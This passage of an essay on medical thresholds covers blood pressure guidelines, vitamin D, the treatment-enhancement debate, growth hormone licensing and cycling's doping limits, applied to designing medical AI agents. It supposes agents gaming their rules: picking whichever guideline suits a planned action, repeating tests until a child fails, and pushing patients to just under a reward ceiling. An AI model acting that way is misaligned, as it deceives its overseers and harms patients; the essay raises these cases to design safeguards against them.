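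That panel lowered the definition of hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017. Muntner and colleagues estimated that the share of US adults with hypertension rose from 31.9% to 45.6%, while the share advised to take drugs rose only from 34.3% to 36.2% (cited in *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline on Chinese adults*). An agent that prescribed to everyone with the diagnosis would therefore treat far more Americans than the panel intended. In South Korea, the same definition would reclassify 5.6 million people from "pre-hypertension" to hypertension, according to *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes*. European guidelines have kept the definition at 140/90, as *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time* describes.

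The *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Jones, 2025), also from the AHA and ACC, recommends drugs for everyone at 140/90 or above. From 130/80 up to that level, it recommends them immediately for people with cardiovascular disease, diabetes or kidney disease, or with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 7.5%. Everyone else in this range should first try measures such as diet and exercise, and start a drug if their pressure is still 130/80 or above after three to six months.

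*Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 420,000 more US adults qualify for drugs under the 2025 guidelines than under the 2017 rules, while *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* (Sayed, Peterson and Navar, 2026) found a possible increase of 19 million. The main difference is that the first study left out low-risk people whose blood pressure stays high after they try to change their habits. The second included them, and its 19 million figure assumes that the changes fail for everyone. The true number depends on how often lifestyle advice works, and Jones acknowledges that its effects are hard to sustain. At age 40, the share of untreated adults who qualify could rise from 13.5% to 34.4%.

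Jones explains that the 7.5% figure roughly matches one of the entry criteria for SPRINT, the trial that found fewer deaths with a lower blood pressure target. It is also the 75th percentile of risk among untreated US adults with a systolic pressure in the 130s. The cut-off therefore marks where some of the good evidence begins, but nobody seems to have calculated it as the point where benefit equals harm. For people below it, Jones concedes that there are "limited data about the net benefit" of starting drugs at 130. The recommendation for them rests partly on a trial that measured two surrogate markers, progression to higher blood pressure and the thickness of the heart muscle.

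By a rough calculation, the benefit could be small. In the trials that Jones cites, each 5-point drop in systolic pressure cut cardiovascular events by about 9% among people without cardiovascular disease. The low-risk group that Sayed and colleagues identified has an average ten-year risk of 2.4%, so a 5-point drop would prevent about 2 events per 1,000 people in ten years, compared with about 7 per 1,000 among people with a 7.5% risk.

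### The defence of lower thresholds

The best argument for treating earlier is that risk doesn't suddenly jump at 140. NephJC's *PREVENT, Detect, Treat* cites a meta-analysis in which cardiovascular risk rose steadily from a pressure of about 115/75. Ten years is also a short horizon for someone of 45. The low-risk group's average 30-year risk is 14.4%, and if the 9% reduction lasted that long, the same 5-point drop would prevent about 13 events per 1,000 people. Treating only people with very high readings can't prevent most heart attacks and strokes, because so many occur in the much larger group with moderate readings.

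But continuous risk doesn't determine where the threshold should be. If it were enough to justify treatment, it would also justify treating a blood pressure of 120. As the threshold falls, the expected benefit per person shrinks, while the side effects and the nuisance of a daily pill stay roughly the same.

Doctors disagree about how to weigh the benefits and harms of lower blood pressure targets. Ebell and Slawson (2025), in *BP Target Should Be a Shared Decision That Balances Benefits and Harms*, compare guidelines and find that specialist panels mostly aim for pressures below 130/80, while primary care and mixed panels mostly accept 140/90 or 150/90. McDaniel and Jenkins (2026), in *Benefits vs Harms of More Intensive Systolic BP Targets*, reply that newer trials support the lower target. They cite a meta-analysis in which intensive treatment prevented one major cardiovascular event for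 every 58 patients and caused one adverse event for every 55. They describe the adverse events as generally mild.

Ebell and Slawson answer that 83% of the data came from trials in China, the largest of which compared a final systolic pressure of 126 with one of 156, so the control patients were badly undertreated. They also doubt that the Chinese trials recorded all the harms. Even taken at face value, the two figures are so close that the decision depends on V. A patient who considered a fainting spell a tenth as bad as a stroke should probably accept the treatment, but a frail patient who could break a hip by fainting might reasonably refuse.

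### Prediabetes and vitamin D

Prediabetes is defined entirely by thresholds. In 2003 the American Diabetes Association (ADA) lowered its cut-off for raised fasting glucose from 110 mg/dL to 100, while the World Health Organization kept 110, so a person at 105 has prediabetes under the ADA definition but normal glucose under the WHO's. There is good evidence that treatment at this stage has some effect. In the US Diabetes Prevention Program, a large trial published in 2002, a diet and exercise programme cut progression to diabetes by 58%, and metformin cut it by 31%. But "progression to diabetes" mostly means crossing another glucose threshold, so an agent that counted each avoided diagnosis as a full benefit would overestimate B.

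More rarely, a committee withdraws a threshold, as happened with vitamin D. In 2011 the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, defined a blood level of at least 30 ng/mL as sufficient. The US Institute of Medicine concluded the same year that 20 was enough for bone health in 97.5% of people, and 16 in about half. Treating everyone below 20 as deficient would therefore mislabel many people who have enough vitamin D.

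McCartney, McDonnell and colleagues (2024), in *Vitamin D Insufficiency and Epistemic Humility*, explain why the Society abandoned its definition. The 2011 panel had relied heavily on surrogate measures such as calcium absorption. By 2024 there were large randomised trials, but a new panel couldn't find a level below which supplements clearly helped. In adults aged 50 to 74, supplements had no clear net benefit even among people who started below 20 to 24. Among people over 75, supplements seemed to reduce deaths slightly, whether or not their vitamin D was low. The Society now suggests extra vitamin D for that age group, and it advises healthy adults under 75 against both routine tests and extra doses (Endocrine Society, 2024).

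The panel rated its certainty as very low, and *Revisiting Vitamin D Guidelines* (2024) criticises the panel for ignoring studies of association. But after the haematocrit trials, a committee's preference for randomised evidence is understandable.

The old threshold stayed in use after it was withdrawn. When McCartney and colleagues wrote, two of the largest US laboratory companies still gave a normal range of 30 to 100, while Mayo Clinic Laboratories listed 20 to 50 as optimal. A patient with a level of 25 would be low at one laboratory and fine at another. NEJM Journal Watch reports that many clinicians still test routinely and aim for more than 30. An agent that acted on the laboratory's flag would do the same.

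### Checking a new definition

In 2017 Jenny Doust, one of Moynihan's co-authors on the 2013 study, and colleagues published a checklist for panels that want to change a disease definition. The panel first states what will change, how many more people will have the disease, and why it is considering the change. It then assesses how well the new definition predicts outcomes that matter to patients and how reliable the measurements are. Finally, it estimates the benefits and harms for the people whom only the new definition includes. This last step matters most because a treatment's average benefit across all patients can hide a negligible benefit for the mildest cases.

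*A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset criterion* applied the checklist to a change that let doctors diagnose ADHD in people whose symptoms began later in childhood. Critics had called the old cut-off, age 7, arbitrary. But the evidence for the change was limited and often at high risk of bias, and the reviewers found no research supporting a related decision to stop requiring that symptoms cause impairment by the cut-off age. A developer could ask the same questions before loading any new threshold into an agent.

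### When guidelines conflict or change overnight

Suppose a 45-year-old man has a blood pressure of 134/78, a low ten-year cardiovascular risk and no other illness. Under the 2025 US guideline, he should start a drug if six months of exercise and less salt don't bring his systolic pressure below 130. The 2024 European guideline, one of those compared in *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape*, recommends drugs at this level only for people at higher risk.

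An agent free to choose between the two guidelines could pick whichever one permitted what it already planned to do. The clinic responsible for it should therefore choose one in advance and have the agent record which version it used. When other respected guidelines disagree, the agent should tell the patient and the doctor, because disagreement often means the benefit is small or depends on the patient's values. For this man, it could recommend the steps both guidelines support, monitor him at home and leave the prescription to him and his doctor. It should also use a proper cuff, since the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* advises against relying on smartwatches for blood pressure. This approach suits conditions that progress slowly, but if guidelines disagreed about a suspected stroke, waiting for a discussion could do more harm than following either one.

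Sudden changes to thresholds are a newer problem. Doctors take years to adopt a new guideline, which delays useful treatments but also gives critics time to find mistakes. An agent could apply a new threshold to millions of patients the night it is published. Before allowing that, a clinic could run the new threshold on past records, count the people it would reclassify and estimate the benefits and harms to them separately, as Doust's checklist requires. The clinic could then apply the threshold first to the patients who have the most to gain.

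The review should be much faster when a guideline changes because of evidence of harm. If an agent had spent six months reviewing the lower haemoglobin target of 2007, it would have kept giving dialysis patients too much epoetin.

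## Is there a principled line between treatment and enhancement?

A purpose limit that allows treatment but not enhancement needs a way to tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines enhancement, in the standard sense, as using biomedical methods to improve people beyond what their health requires. The line between treatment and enhancement can therefore only be as clear as the definition of health it relies on.

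### Health as normal function

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, the US philosopher Christopher Boorse (1977) tries to define health without relying on anyone's values. He begins by rejecting simpler definitions. A disease can't just be an undesirable condition, because being short may harm someone's life more than a minor allergy, yet only the allergy is a disease. It can't be whatever doctors treat, because doctors prescribe contraceptives to healthy people and have no treatment for many diseases. It also can't be whatever is unusual, because red hair is unusual but healthy, and tooth decay is a disease that nearly everyone gets.

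Boorse's own definition has four parts, slightly simplified here:

1. The reference class is a group of organisms with the same functional design, namely an age group of one sex of a species.
2. The normal function of a body part is the contribution it typically makes, within that group, to survival and reproduction.
3. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform all its normal functions with at least typical efficiency.
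4. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these functions below typical efficiency.

This definition explains some otherwise puzzling medical judgements. Haemophilia is a disease because human blood typically clots, but the inability to regrow a lost limb isn't, because no human can do it. For the same reason, being unable to make insulin is a disease but being unable to make vitamin C isn't.

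Boorse's standard also differs from a laboratory's normal range in having no upper limit on how efficiently an organ can work. A long-distance runner's unusually efficient heart is healthy by Boorse's definition. Too much thyroid hormone is still a disease, because the thyroid's function is to supply the right amount.

Boorse holds that whether a condition is a disease and whether a doctor should treat it are separate questions, and that the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

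### What medicine owes people

Norman Daniels, another US philosopher, used Boorse's account to work out what health care a society owes its members. His argument in *Just Health Care* (1985) builds on John Rawls's principle that people should have fair equality of opportunity. Disease and disability reduce the range of life plans open to people. Health care that protects normal function therefore protects their fair share of opportunity, and a just society has to provide it. But society doesn't have to remove every difference between people. Someone with an ordinary memory has no claim to an excellent one, even if it would open up more careers.

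So for Daniels the line limits obligations without necessarily forbidding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the idea of futile treatment, which also marks where a doctor's duty ends. Patients can't demand enhancement as a right and insurers may decline to pay for it, but a willing doctor may still provide it to a willing adult.

Even on this view, a society's obligation to provide care doesn't match disease exactly. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), Daniels and three co-authors accept that a society may be unable to afford treatment for every impairment, and that it may owe people some medical services that treat no impairment.

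### Johnny and Billy

In 1990 two US paediatricians, David Allen and Norman Fost, described a case that became the standard objection to the line. Johnny and Billy are both 11, and doctors expect each to be about 160 cm (5 feet 3 inches) tall as an adult. A brain tumour has left Johnny with too little growth hormone. Billy has a normal amount, but his parents are very short. By Boorse's definition, only Johnny has a disease, so only he has a claim to growth hormone injections.

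Yet neither boy chose to be short, and both can expect the same teasing. The New Atlantis' *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man* adds that wanting treatment is equally reasonable in both cases.

*From Chance to Choice* offers only a "limited" defence of the line. Any rule that a health system can apply in public will produce some hard cases, and the alternatives may be worse. If everyone with an unchosen disadvantage were owed medical help, people who are shy, plain or slow at arithmetic would be owed it too. Height raises a further problem. Much of its advantage comes from being taller than other people, so if every short child grew by 5 cm, some would still be the shortest in their class.

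*Equality and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* argues that neither of the book's rationales justifies the model or the results it is meant to produce. A simple alternative is to ignore the cause and treat any child who is likely to be shorter than some agreed height and likely to respond. Allen and Fost favoured a rule of this kind. It is fairer than a rule based on diagnosis because it would treat Johnny and Billy alike, and it would still limit who gets treatment.

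Growth hormone would be worth giving to short children without a deficiency only if short stature is a serious disadvantage and the injections reduce that disadvantage. Allen (2017) wrote that this use, which US regulators had by then approved, arose from "intuitive, deep-seated assumptions" about both points and the drug's safety.

### Vaccines and other prevention

A vaccine gives a healthy child better defences against measles than children typically have. If raising function above the typical level is enhancement, then vaccination is enhancement, but almost everyone considers it ordinary medicine.

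Boorse has a reasonable answer. A mutation that made someone immune to colds would be good for that person's health because it would prevent colds, but people without the mutation don't have a disease. A vaccine is valuable for the same reason. Daniels's later article, *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (2000), also defines treatment to include services that prevent disease.

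People can describe almost any improvement as prevention, which blurs the line between treatment and enhancement. Stronger muscles prevent falls, and a drug that slowed ageing would prevent most serious diseases. One response is to require a diagnosable problem or risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would permit a genetic "vaccine" against predictable muscle damage, but not attempts to improve traits that are at no such risk.

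Statins are a problem even for this narrower rule, because they helped people with ordinary cholesterol in the JUPITER trial. Good evidence that statins prevent disease in such people justifies using them, whether we call that use treatment or enhancement.

### Choosing the comparison group

Boorse compares people with others of the same age and sex. In *What is it to be healthy?*, Kingma (2007) asks what justifies this choice. If the comparison group were heavy drinkers, a badly damaged liver could be typical and therefore healthy. This is plainly the wrong group, but Boorse can't reject it by saying that heavy drinkers have diseased livers, because his definition is supposed to establish which livers are diseased.

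Kingma argues that biology doesn't pick out the right groups. People with Down's syndrome, for example, form a natural and easily recognised group with a genetic basis, just as men do. Kingma then imagines a rival theory identical to Boorse's except that it also groups people by sexual orientation. Homosexuality is a disease on Boorse's theory, because it reduces reproduction below the typical level for men, but it is healthy on the rival theory. No biological fact shows which theory is correct, so choosing between them is a value judgement.

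Boorse accepted the conclusion that homosexuality is a disease in this technical sense, but denied that it is bad or needs treatment. He also replied that his definition describes the groups doctors use, and that the rival groups exist only in philosophers' minds.

Osteoporosis is a good test of this reply. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, traces how doctors came to define the disease as a bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for *young* women. They apply this standard even to women of 80 and to older men. Low bone density is typical in old age, so a comparison with other 80-year-olds would have classed many fragile skeletons as normal. Doctors chose young women as the comparison group because this helped them predict fractures. In 2010, about 22 million women and 5.5 million men in the European Union had osteoporosis by this definition.

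Boorse has suggested that old age may not be a natural stage of human life, in which case young adults would be the right standard for everyone. But he recognises that the menopause would then be a disease. Another attempt to rescue Boorse's theory allows separate standards only for groups whose shared traits don't lower survival or reproduction below the species average. Kingma (2012) answers in *A note on being healthy* that men die at higher rates than women at all ages, which seems to rule out a separate standard for men.

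*Health and Reference Classes* (2020) defends Boorse by arguing that the charge of circularity asks too much of a definition, and that naturalists needn't accept that personal or cultural values separate health from disease. That may be enough to save a theory of health, but the definition of osteoporosis still depends on values, because doctors chose its comparison group in order to prevent fractures. Very few people would object to that goal, so the choice isn't arbitrary, but anyone who uses the diagnosis as a limit should know why doctors chose that group.

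### Where dysfunction begins

Most bodily functions vary continuously, so even with the right comparison group, someone has to decide how low is too low. *Defining Dysfunction* (Schwartz, 2007) gives the example of Mr Smith, a 70-year-old whose heart once pumped out 50% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. That is below the average of about 60% but still normal. The figure has now fallen to 20%, and he is in hospital with heart failure. His heart became dysfunctional somewhere between 50% and 20%, but the measurements alone don't determine where.

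Boorse accepts that the cut-off is a convention, but considers the problem mostly academic because most diseases are far from any reasonable line. Schwartz shows that the problem isn't always academic. Suppose that the lowest 2% or so in each group count as dysfunctional. Alzheimer's disease affects about 16% of people over 85, so most people of that age with the disease would count as normal. And in a group of 20-year-old men who all had strong hearts, the lowest 2% would count as having a heart problem.

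The theory of "harmful dysfunction" proposed by Jerome Wakefield, a US scholar of mental disorder, deals with the second case. It holds that a condition is a disorder only if it harms the person by the standards of their culture and results from an internal mechanism failing to do what natural selection shaped it to do. The young men come to no harm, so they have no disorder. By the same reasoning, South Korea's overdiagnosed thyroid cancers weren't disorders. Wakefield explicitly includes value judgements in the definition, while Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique*, restates the view that medicine's basic distinction is between normal and pathological conditions.

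Natural selection doesn't supply a cut-off either. Schwartz imagines five inherited variants whose carriers have on average 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. Selection favours each variant over those with fewer offspring, so there is no point at which the "selected" variants begin. Selection also can't be used to classify Mr Smith's weak heart, because it isn't inherited.

Schwartz proposes setting the line according to the consequences of low function. In a hypothetical example, two areas of the brain lose cells as people age. Symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease appear in people in the lowest 30% for the first area, but only in the lowest 2% for the second. Schwartz would count 30% of people as having a dysfunction in the first area and 2% in the second. Consequences count only if they significantly reduce an activity that has long been standard in the species, so a man isn't ill just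 because vanity makes him want a higher heart reading.

This is a sensible way to draw the line, but it leaves room for judgement about how bad the consequences have to be. In *Rethinking Health*, Schroeder raises the possibility that "healthier than" is a more basic idea than "healthy", much as "taller than" is more basic than "tall". If that is right, people can agree that Mr Smith's heart was healthier at 50% than at 20% even if there is no fact about exactly where disease began. A cut-off would then be a tool that could be set differently for different purposes.

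### Ageing and disability

Nearly everyone in their fifties has trouble focusing on small print. Because this is typical of their age group, it isn't a disease by Boorse's definition, even though it is a nuisance and reading glasses correct it. Many more serious effects of ageing are typical too. Boorse admits that his theory conflicts with some medical texts here, and he treats ageing as an unsolved anomaly. Schwartz cites other writers who conclude that ageing is a disease that everyone gets.

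Daniels's answer is to make opportunity depend on age as well. In *Justice between Age Groups*, he asks how a prudent person would divide health care over a whole lifetime, knowing that everyone who lives long enough passes through each stage. Such a person would want to be able to do at 80 what people typically do at that age. That would support a hip replacement for someone who can no longer walk to the shops, but it wouldn't give an 80-year-old a claim to the mobility of a 30-year-old. This is a fair way to share a limited budget, but it doesn't justify refusing an older person a safe treatment that happens to restore a younger person's abilities.

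Disability critics also object to using typical functioning as medicine's goal or limit. The philosopher Anita Silvers warned of medicine's "fatal attraction to normalizing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether powered wheelchairs should slow down after the distance at which a walking person would tire, to avoid "enhancing" their users, which would be absurd. Many deaf people who sign don't think of deafness as a loss. Neurodiversity advocates make a similar case about autism and ADHD, and argue that pressure on autistic people to behave typically can itself be harmful.

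Boorse could reply that an atypical condition need not require treatment, and Daniels that ramps and sign language interpreters also protect opportunity. Both replies are fair, but anyone who makes them gives up typical function as a goal of care. The critics have a weaker case against using impairment to decide who is entitled to help, because many disabled people need their impairment recognized to get support they want. Some philosophers now define health by what a person is able to do. Hundertmark (2026) describes this approach as a way to avoid the extremes, including purely biological theories like Boorse's.

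### Doing without the line

Other philosophers judge enhancement without first deciding what is normal. The most direct alternative is the welfarist view of Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane, which defines an enhancement as any change to a person's biology or psychology that improves their chances of a good life in their circumstances. Treating disease is therefore just one kind of enhancement. On this view, the cause of a boy's short stature doesn't matter, so Johnny and Billy have equal claims if they would benefit equally. Russell Blackford, writing for the technology think tank IEET, objected that the definition is so broad that it could include nutrition, sports training and academic study.

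Welfarism gives a better account than Boorse's of why anyone should care about health, but it gives an agent no stopping point.

The reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006, is a check for bias in favour of the way things are. Someone who believes that raising people's intelligence would be bad overall is asked whether lowering it would also be bad. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they merely prefer what they are used to.

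Many physiological values pass this test easily. For example, too much or too little thyroid hormone causes illness, for well-understood reasons. Ordinary LDL cholesterol levels don't pass, as the statin trials showed. But the test doesn't show that any particular change is safe, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and costs of a change can be good reasons not to make it.

Michael Sandel, a US political philosopher, defends the line on different grounds. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he objects to the desire for mastery behind enhancement, especially when parents try to design their children. He argues that people who see their talents as gifts have reason to be humble and to share with those who were less lucky. If talents became a matter of choice, successful people would feel they owed others less, and people might blame those who declined to enhance themselves. He accepts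 treating disease because it lets natural abilities flourish.

The worry about blame is realistic. If an agent offered every tired worker a stimulant, those who refused might get less sympathy. But Sandel's argument for a line has a serious gap. Diseases are also unchosen, so he needs some other way to say which parts of our nature to accept, and this leads back to Boorse's problem. The philosopher Frances Kamm also points out that people can want an enhancement for the good it brings, without desiring mastery. And objections to designing other people don't apply to an adult who asks for a better memory.

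Bostrom and Anders Sandberg offer a reason for caution that doesn't depend on a moral line between treatment and enhancement. In their evolutionary heuristic (2009), they start by asking why, if a proposed enhancement would be so good, humans haven't already evolved that way. They describe three kinds of good answer.

- Conditions have changed. A brain that burned more energy would have been costly when food was scarce, but this matters less where food is plentiful.
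- Evolution favours reproduction, and people want other things as well. Selection does little to prevent heart attacks at 70, for instance.
- Evolution couldn't get there. Humans have lost the ability to make vitamin C, and evolution has no easy way to restore it.

If none of these answers is convincing, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. Extra red blood cells, for example, would carry more oxygen, but they also thicken the blood. The heuristic is only a guide to where to look for drawbacks. People can usually invent a plausible evolutionary explanation, so a human trial is much stronger evidence than one of these answers.

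### What is left for a purpose limit

None of the theories of normal function supports the simplest purpose limit, which would bar an agent from enhancement altogether. Boorse's definition implies nothing about what doctors should do, and Daniels's line only limits what society must provide. A strict bar would also have bad results. Pregnancy and labour are normal processes, so an agent that could only treat disease would have to refuse requests for contraception and for pain relief during childbirth.

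A ban on enhancement would also be easy to get around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cosmetic surgeons who justify their work as relief for psychological suffering, and an agent could similarly find a diagnosis for a healthy customer. A developer may still have good reason to restrict an agent that adjusts heart failure drugs to that one job, but that restriction doesn't require a line between treatment and enhancement.

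A higher burden of proof for enhancement has better support. A healthy person usually has less to gain from a drug than a patient does, while the side effects may be the same. A stimulant that seriously harmed one user in 1,000 might be worthwhile for someone with narcolepsy who keeps falling asleep during the day, but not for a student who wants to revise for an extra hour. Weighing benefit against harm is enough to reach this conclusion, without a line between treatment and enhancement. The extra burden is useful because trials mostly enrol people who have the condition, so an agent has to guess the benefit for everyone else and may overestimate it. The agent should therefore need direct evidence from similar healthy people on an outcome they care about, a standard that contraception would easily meet.

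An argument in Boorse's paper that is less discussed than its definition supports requiring a user's request before an agent pursues enhancement. Treatments for disease all have the same goal, normal function, but improvements beyond it have different goals. Nobody can become both the best marathon runner and the best weightlifter that their body allows. Medical knowledge isn't enough to decide between such goals, so an agent that picked one on the user's behalf would be imposing its own idea of a good life.

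So an agent could bring up a dangerous disease, or offer a vaccine with good evidence behind it, without being asked. It should wait to be asked before proposing to make a healthy person calmer, taller or more alert. The same applies to changing a lifelong trait that the person isn't complaining about, such as deafness or autism, even if a medical text lists it as a disorder. Any intervention would still require consent, except in emergencies, such as when the patient is unconscious.

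A request protects users less than it seems to, because an agent can prompt one by telling a user that their deep sleep is below the recommended level. When the patient is a child, the request may also reflect someone else's wishes. Billy is 11, and his parents may be the ones who want him to be taller. A request also doesn't make a harmful drug safe, so the agent would still have to apply the burden of proof.

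With both requirements in place, an agent often doesn't have to decide what counts as a disease. The tired 75-year-old has asked for help, but given the TRUST trial's results, the agent shouldn't recommend levothyroxine for her tiredness, whether or not her TSH of 5.2 counts as a disease. If she had come about a sore knee and her tests had shown a TSH of 25 with very little thyroxine, the agent should have told her about the results without being asked.

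## How has the line held up in drug licensing, sport and device law?

Drug regulators, sports authorities and device regulators have all had to turn "normal" into a rule without an agreed theory of health. Their experience is useful for limiting an agent because families, athletes and companies had strong reasons to look for ways around these rules, and an agent trained to raise a score would have a similar reason.

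### Growth hormone for short, healthy children

Doctors began treating children who lack growth hormone in the late 1950s. The hormone first came from the pituitary glands of corpses, and it gave at least 226 children a fatal brain disease (Murano 2020, *A Disability Bioethics Reading of the FDA and EMA Evaluations*). A safer and much more plentiful synthetic version arrived in 1985, and regulators gradually approved it for other conditions that stunt growth.

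In July 2003 the FDA approved Humatrope, Eli Lilly's brand of growth hormone, for idiopathic short stature, meaning children who are very short although doctors can find nothing wrong with them. To qualify, a child had to be more than 2.25 standard deviations below the average height for their age and sex, which is the shortest 1.2% of children. For boys, that cutoff corresponds to an adult height of less than 5 feet 3 inches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA OKs Growth Hormone for Short Kids*. This puts Billy, the healthy boy with very short parents, at the limit. Grimberg and Kanter, in *US Growth Hormone Use in the Idiopathic Short Stature Era*, estimate that the approval raised the number of eligible US children from about 21,000 to about 890,000.

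The FDA denied that it had approved an enhancement. "This is not cosmetic use," its head of endocrinology told reporters. According to Pink Sheet's *Commissioner McClellan sizes up Humatrope* (2003), the agency's commissioner said the decision involved no fundamental judgements, "philosophical or otherwise", about short stature.

Murano's reading of the documents makes this hard to accept. No study had shown that the hormone improved short children's quality of life or psychological health. The FDA nevertheless considered a gain of 7 cm meaningful, partly because it brought children's height into the normal range. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency refused to approve another brand of the same hormone for the same use. It described the children as healthy and a gain of 6 to 7 cm as "only modest", and wanted evidence of some benefit besides height to weigh against possible risks such as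 tumours and diabetes. The two agencies disagreed mainly about whether reaching a normal height is a benefit in itself.

Later estimates of the gain are smaller. *Isolated Growth Hormone Deficiency and Idiopathic Short Stature* cites a meta-analysis by Rahmati and colleagues that puts it at 3.4 to 4.2 cm. China Daily (2006) reports a calculation by the physician Joyce Lee that two extra inches (5 cm) from the treatment cost about $100,000 on average, though some children gained twice that height and others gained nothing.

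### Who got the hormone

Grimberg and Kanter found that the rate of growth hormone use among privately insured US children rose steadily from 5.1 per 10,000 in 2001 to 14.6 in 2016, with no jump around the 2003 approval. If every child below the height cut-off had received it, the rate would have been about 120 per 10,000. Lilly had agreed to market the new use only to specialists, some families didn't want years of injections, and insurers often refused to pay.

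Grimberg, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in the management of healthy short youth following GH stimulation testing*, note that insurers liken the treatment to cosmetic medicine, a description the FDA had rejected. Healio's *Coverage for pediatric GH therapy varies widely in idiopathic short stature* (2018) describes 47 requests on behalf of healthy short children. Insurers approved seven at first and ten more on appeal, and their decisions were unrelated to how short the children were. Of the 30 families they turned down, 12 paid for the hormone themselves and 10 got it through drug companies' assistance programmes. *Gender Bias in U.S. Pediatric Growth Hormone Treatment* found that boys made up 74% of those receiving the hormone for idiopathic short stature, although boys and girls were equally likely to fall below the cut-off.

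Insurers were more willing to pay to treat growth hormone deficiency, which counts as a disease. To diagnose it, doctors usually give the child a drug that should trigger a burst of growth hormone, then measure the peak. A peak below 10 ng/ml traditionally suggested a deficiency, though some specialists now prefer a cut-off of 7. The test is poor with either cut-off. Grimberg and colleagues cite a study of 472 normally growing children in which a high percentage fell below the cut-off. In another study, laboratories remeasured samples from 47 tests, and 36% of the tests indicated a deficiency with one assay and 15% with another.

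Grimberg and colleagues then followed 115 healthy short children for about two years after they took the test at a Philadelphia children's hospital.

| Peak growth hormone (ng/ml) | Children | Started growth hormone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7 | 27 | 25 (93%) |
| 7 to 10 | 27 | 20 (74%) |
| 10 or above | 61 | 17 (28%) |

Treatment followed the test result fairly closely, even though the test is bad at telling healthy children from deficient ones. For many of these children, only the peak separated a diagnosis of deficiency from one of idiopathic short stature. Grimberg and colleagues suspect that insurers' refusal to cover the second diagnosis affects how strictly people define the first. *Controversies in the Definition and Treatment of Idiopathic Short Stature (ISS)* concludes more bluntly, from 50 years of practice, that "the availability of GH dictated diagnosis". This doesn't prove that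 any doctor mislabelled a child on purpose, but when payment depends on a label and the test behind it is unreliable, a family that keeps looking has a good chance of finding a doctor who will apply the label.

An agent that orders tests and also records the diagnosis could do the same thing without intending to deceive. Suppose a healthy child has a 20% chance of failing each stimulation test, and the results are independent. If the agent can repeat the test until the child fails, three attempts raise the chance of a failure to 49%. Doctors conventionally require a child to fail both of two tests, which lowers the chance to 4%. So a rule for an agent needs to fix the number of tests in advance, as well as the cut-off.

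### Cycling's 50% limit

Professional cycling tried a ceiling rather than a trigger like the one for growth hormone. Epoetin, a drug that dialysis patients take for anaemia, raises the number of red cells, so the blood can carry more oxygen. Many professional cyclists used it in the 1990s, when no test could detect it. In 1997 the sport's governing body, the UCI, began to measure riders' haematocrit instead, which is the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. A man above 50%, or a woman above 47%, had to stop racing for about two weeks. The UCI called this a health check, not a punishment for doping.

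Riders could now use the limit as a target. A man with a natural haematocrit of 42% could take epoetin until he reached 49% and still pass. Former riders have described testing their own blood with small centrifuges and diluting it with a saline infusion when it was too thick. According to testimony in the US Anti-Doping Agency's 2012 case against Lance Armstrong, a team doctor smuggled a bag of saline past an official for this purpose.

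Laboratory evidence also suggests that the limit still allowed a lot of doping. In 2004 French researchers retested 60 urine samples from the 1998 Tour de France, the second Tour under the new rule, and found epoetin in 44 of them. The urine tests can't show how close to 50% each rider aimed, so the evidence for that comes mostly from the riders themselves.

The limit was also unfair. If blood volume stays the same, a rider who goes from 40% to 50% gains a quarter more red cells, while one who starts at 48% can gain only about 4%. Healthy men who were naturally above 50% needed a special certificate to race.

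The haematocrit limit probably still did some good. Before 1997, some riders reportedly raced with a haematocrit close to 60%, which makes the blood dangerously thick. A ceiling can work as a safety measure even if everyone stays just below it, but it doesn't stop people from using the drug, and it wouldn't stop an agent either. An agent rewarded for improving stamina, with a haematocrit ceiling of 50%, would have every reason to raise each patient to 49%.

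### A separate limit for each athlete

In 2008 the UCI, cycling's governing body, introduced the Athlete Biological Passport, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) adopted it for other sports the following year. The passport uses a personal baseline, an approach doctors have begun to test in the clinic, but the athletes it monitors may be trying to defeat it. A statistical model starts with the range expected for athletes in general and adjusts it with each of the athlete's own results. If a new result falls outside the range expected to contain 99% of results without doping, experts who don't know the athlete's name review the whole record. They look for other explanations, such as illness or training at altitude, before anyone brings a case.

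The passport also combines markers that are hard to control together. One of its measures is the OFF-score:

OFF-score = haemoglobin (g/L) − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

Reticulocytes are newly made red cells. A rider who stops taking epoetin shortly before a race keeps the extra red cells for a while, but his body responds by making fewer new ones. Suppose he usually has a haemoglobin of 150 and 1% reticulocytes, which gives a score of 90. After a course of epoetin, he might have a haemoglobin of 160 and 0.4% reticulocytes, which gives a score of 122. His haematocrit would be only about 48%, low enough to pass the old check, but the jump in his score would look suspicious.

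Extreme reticulocyte values became much rarer among professional cyclists after the passport arrived, which suggests that riders at least doped less heavily. But athletes can dope and stay within a personal range too. In 2011 the Australian researcher Michael Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers small doses of epoetin twice a week for up to 12 weeks. Their total haemoglobin rose by about a tenth, and the passport software flagged none of them. An athlete who dopes from the first sample could also end up with a baseline that makes later doping look normal.

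Individual limits don't remove the incentive to push against them, but they leave much less to gain. For an agent that adjusts drugs, the equivalent would be a limit on how far it can move a patient from their own earlier values. Its designers could also monitor a second marker that the agent isn't rewarded for moving.

### Exemptions for athletes who are ill

Sport also has a purpose limit. An athlete with type 1 diabetes needs insulin, which is otherwise banned, and can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. WADA's rules set four conditions:

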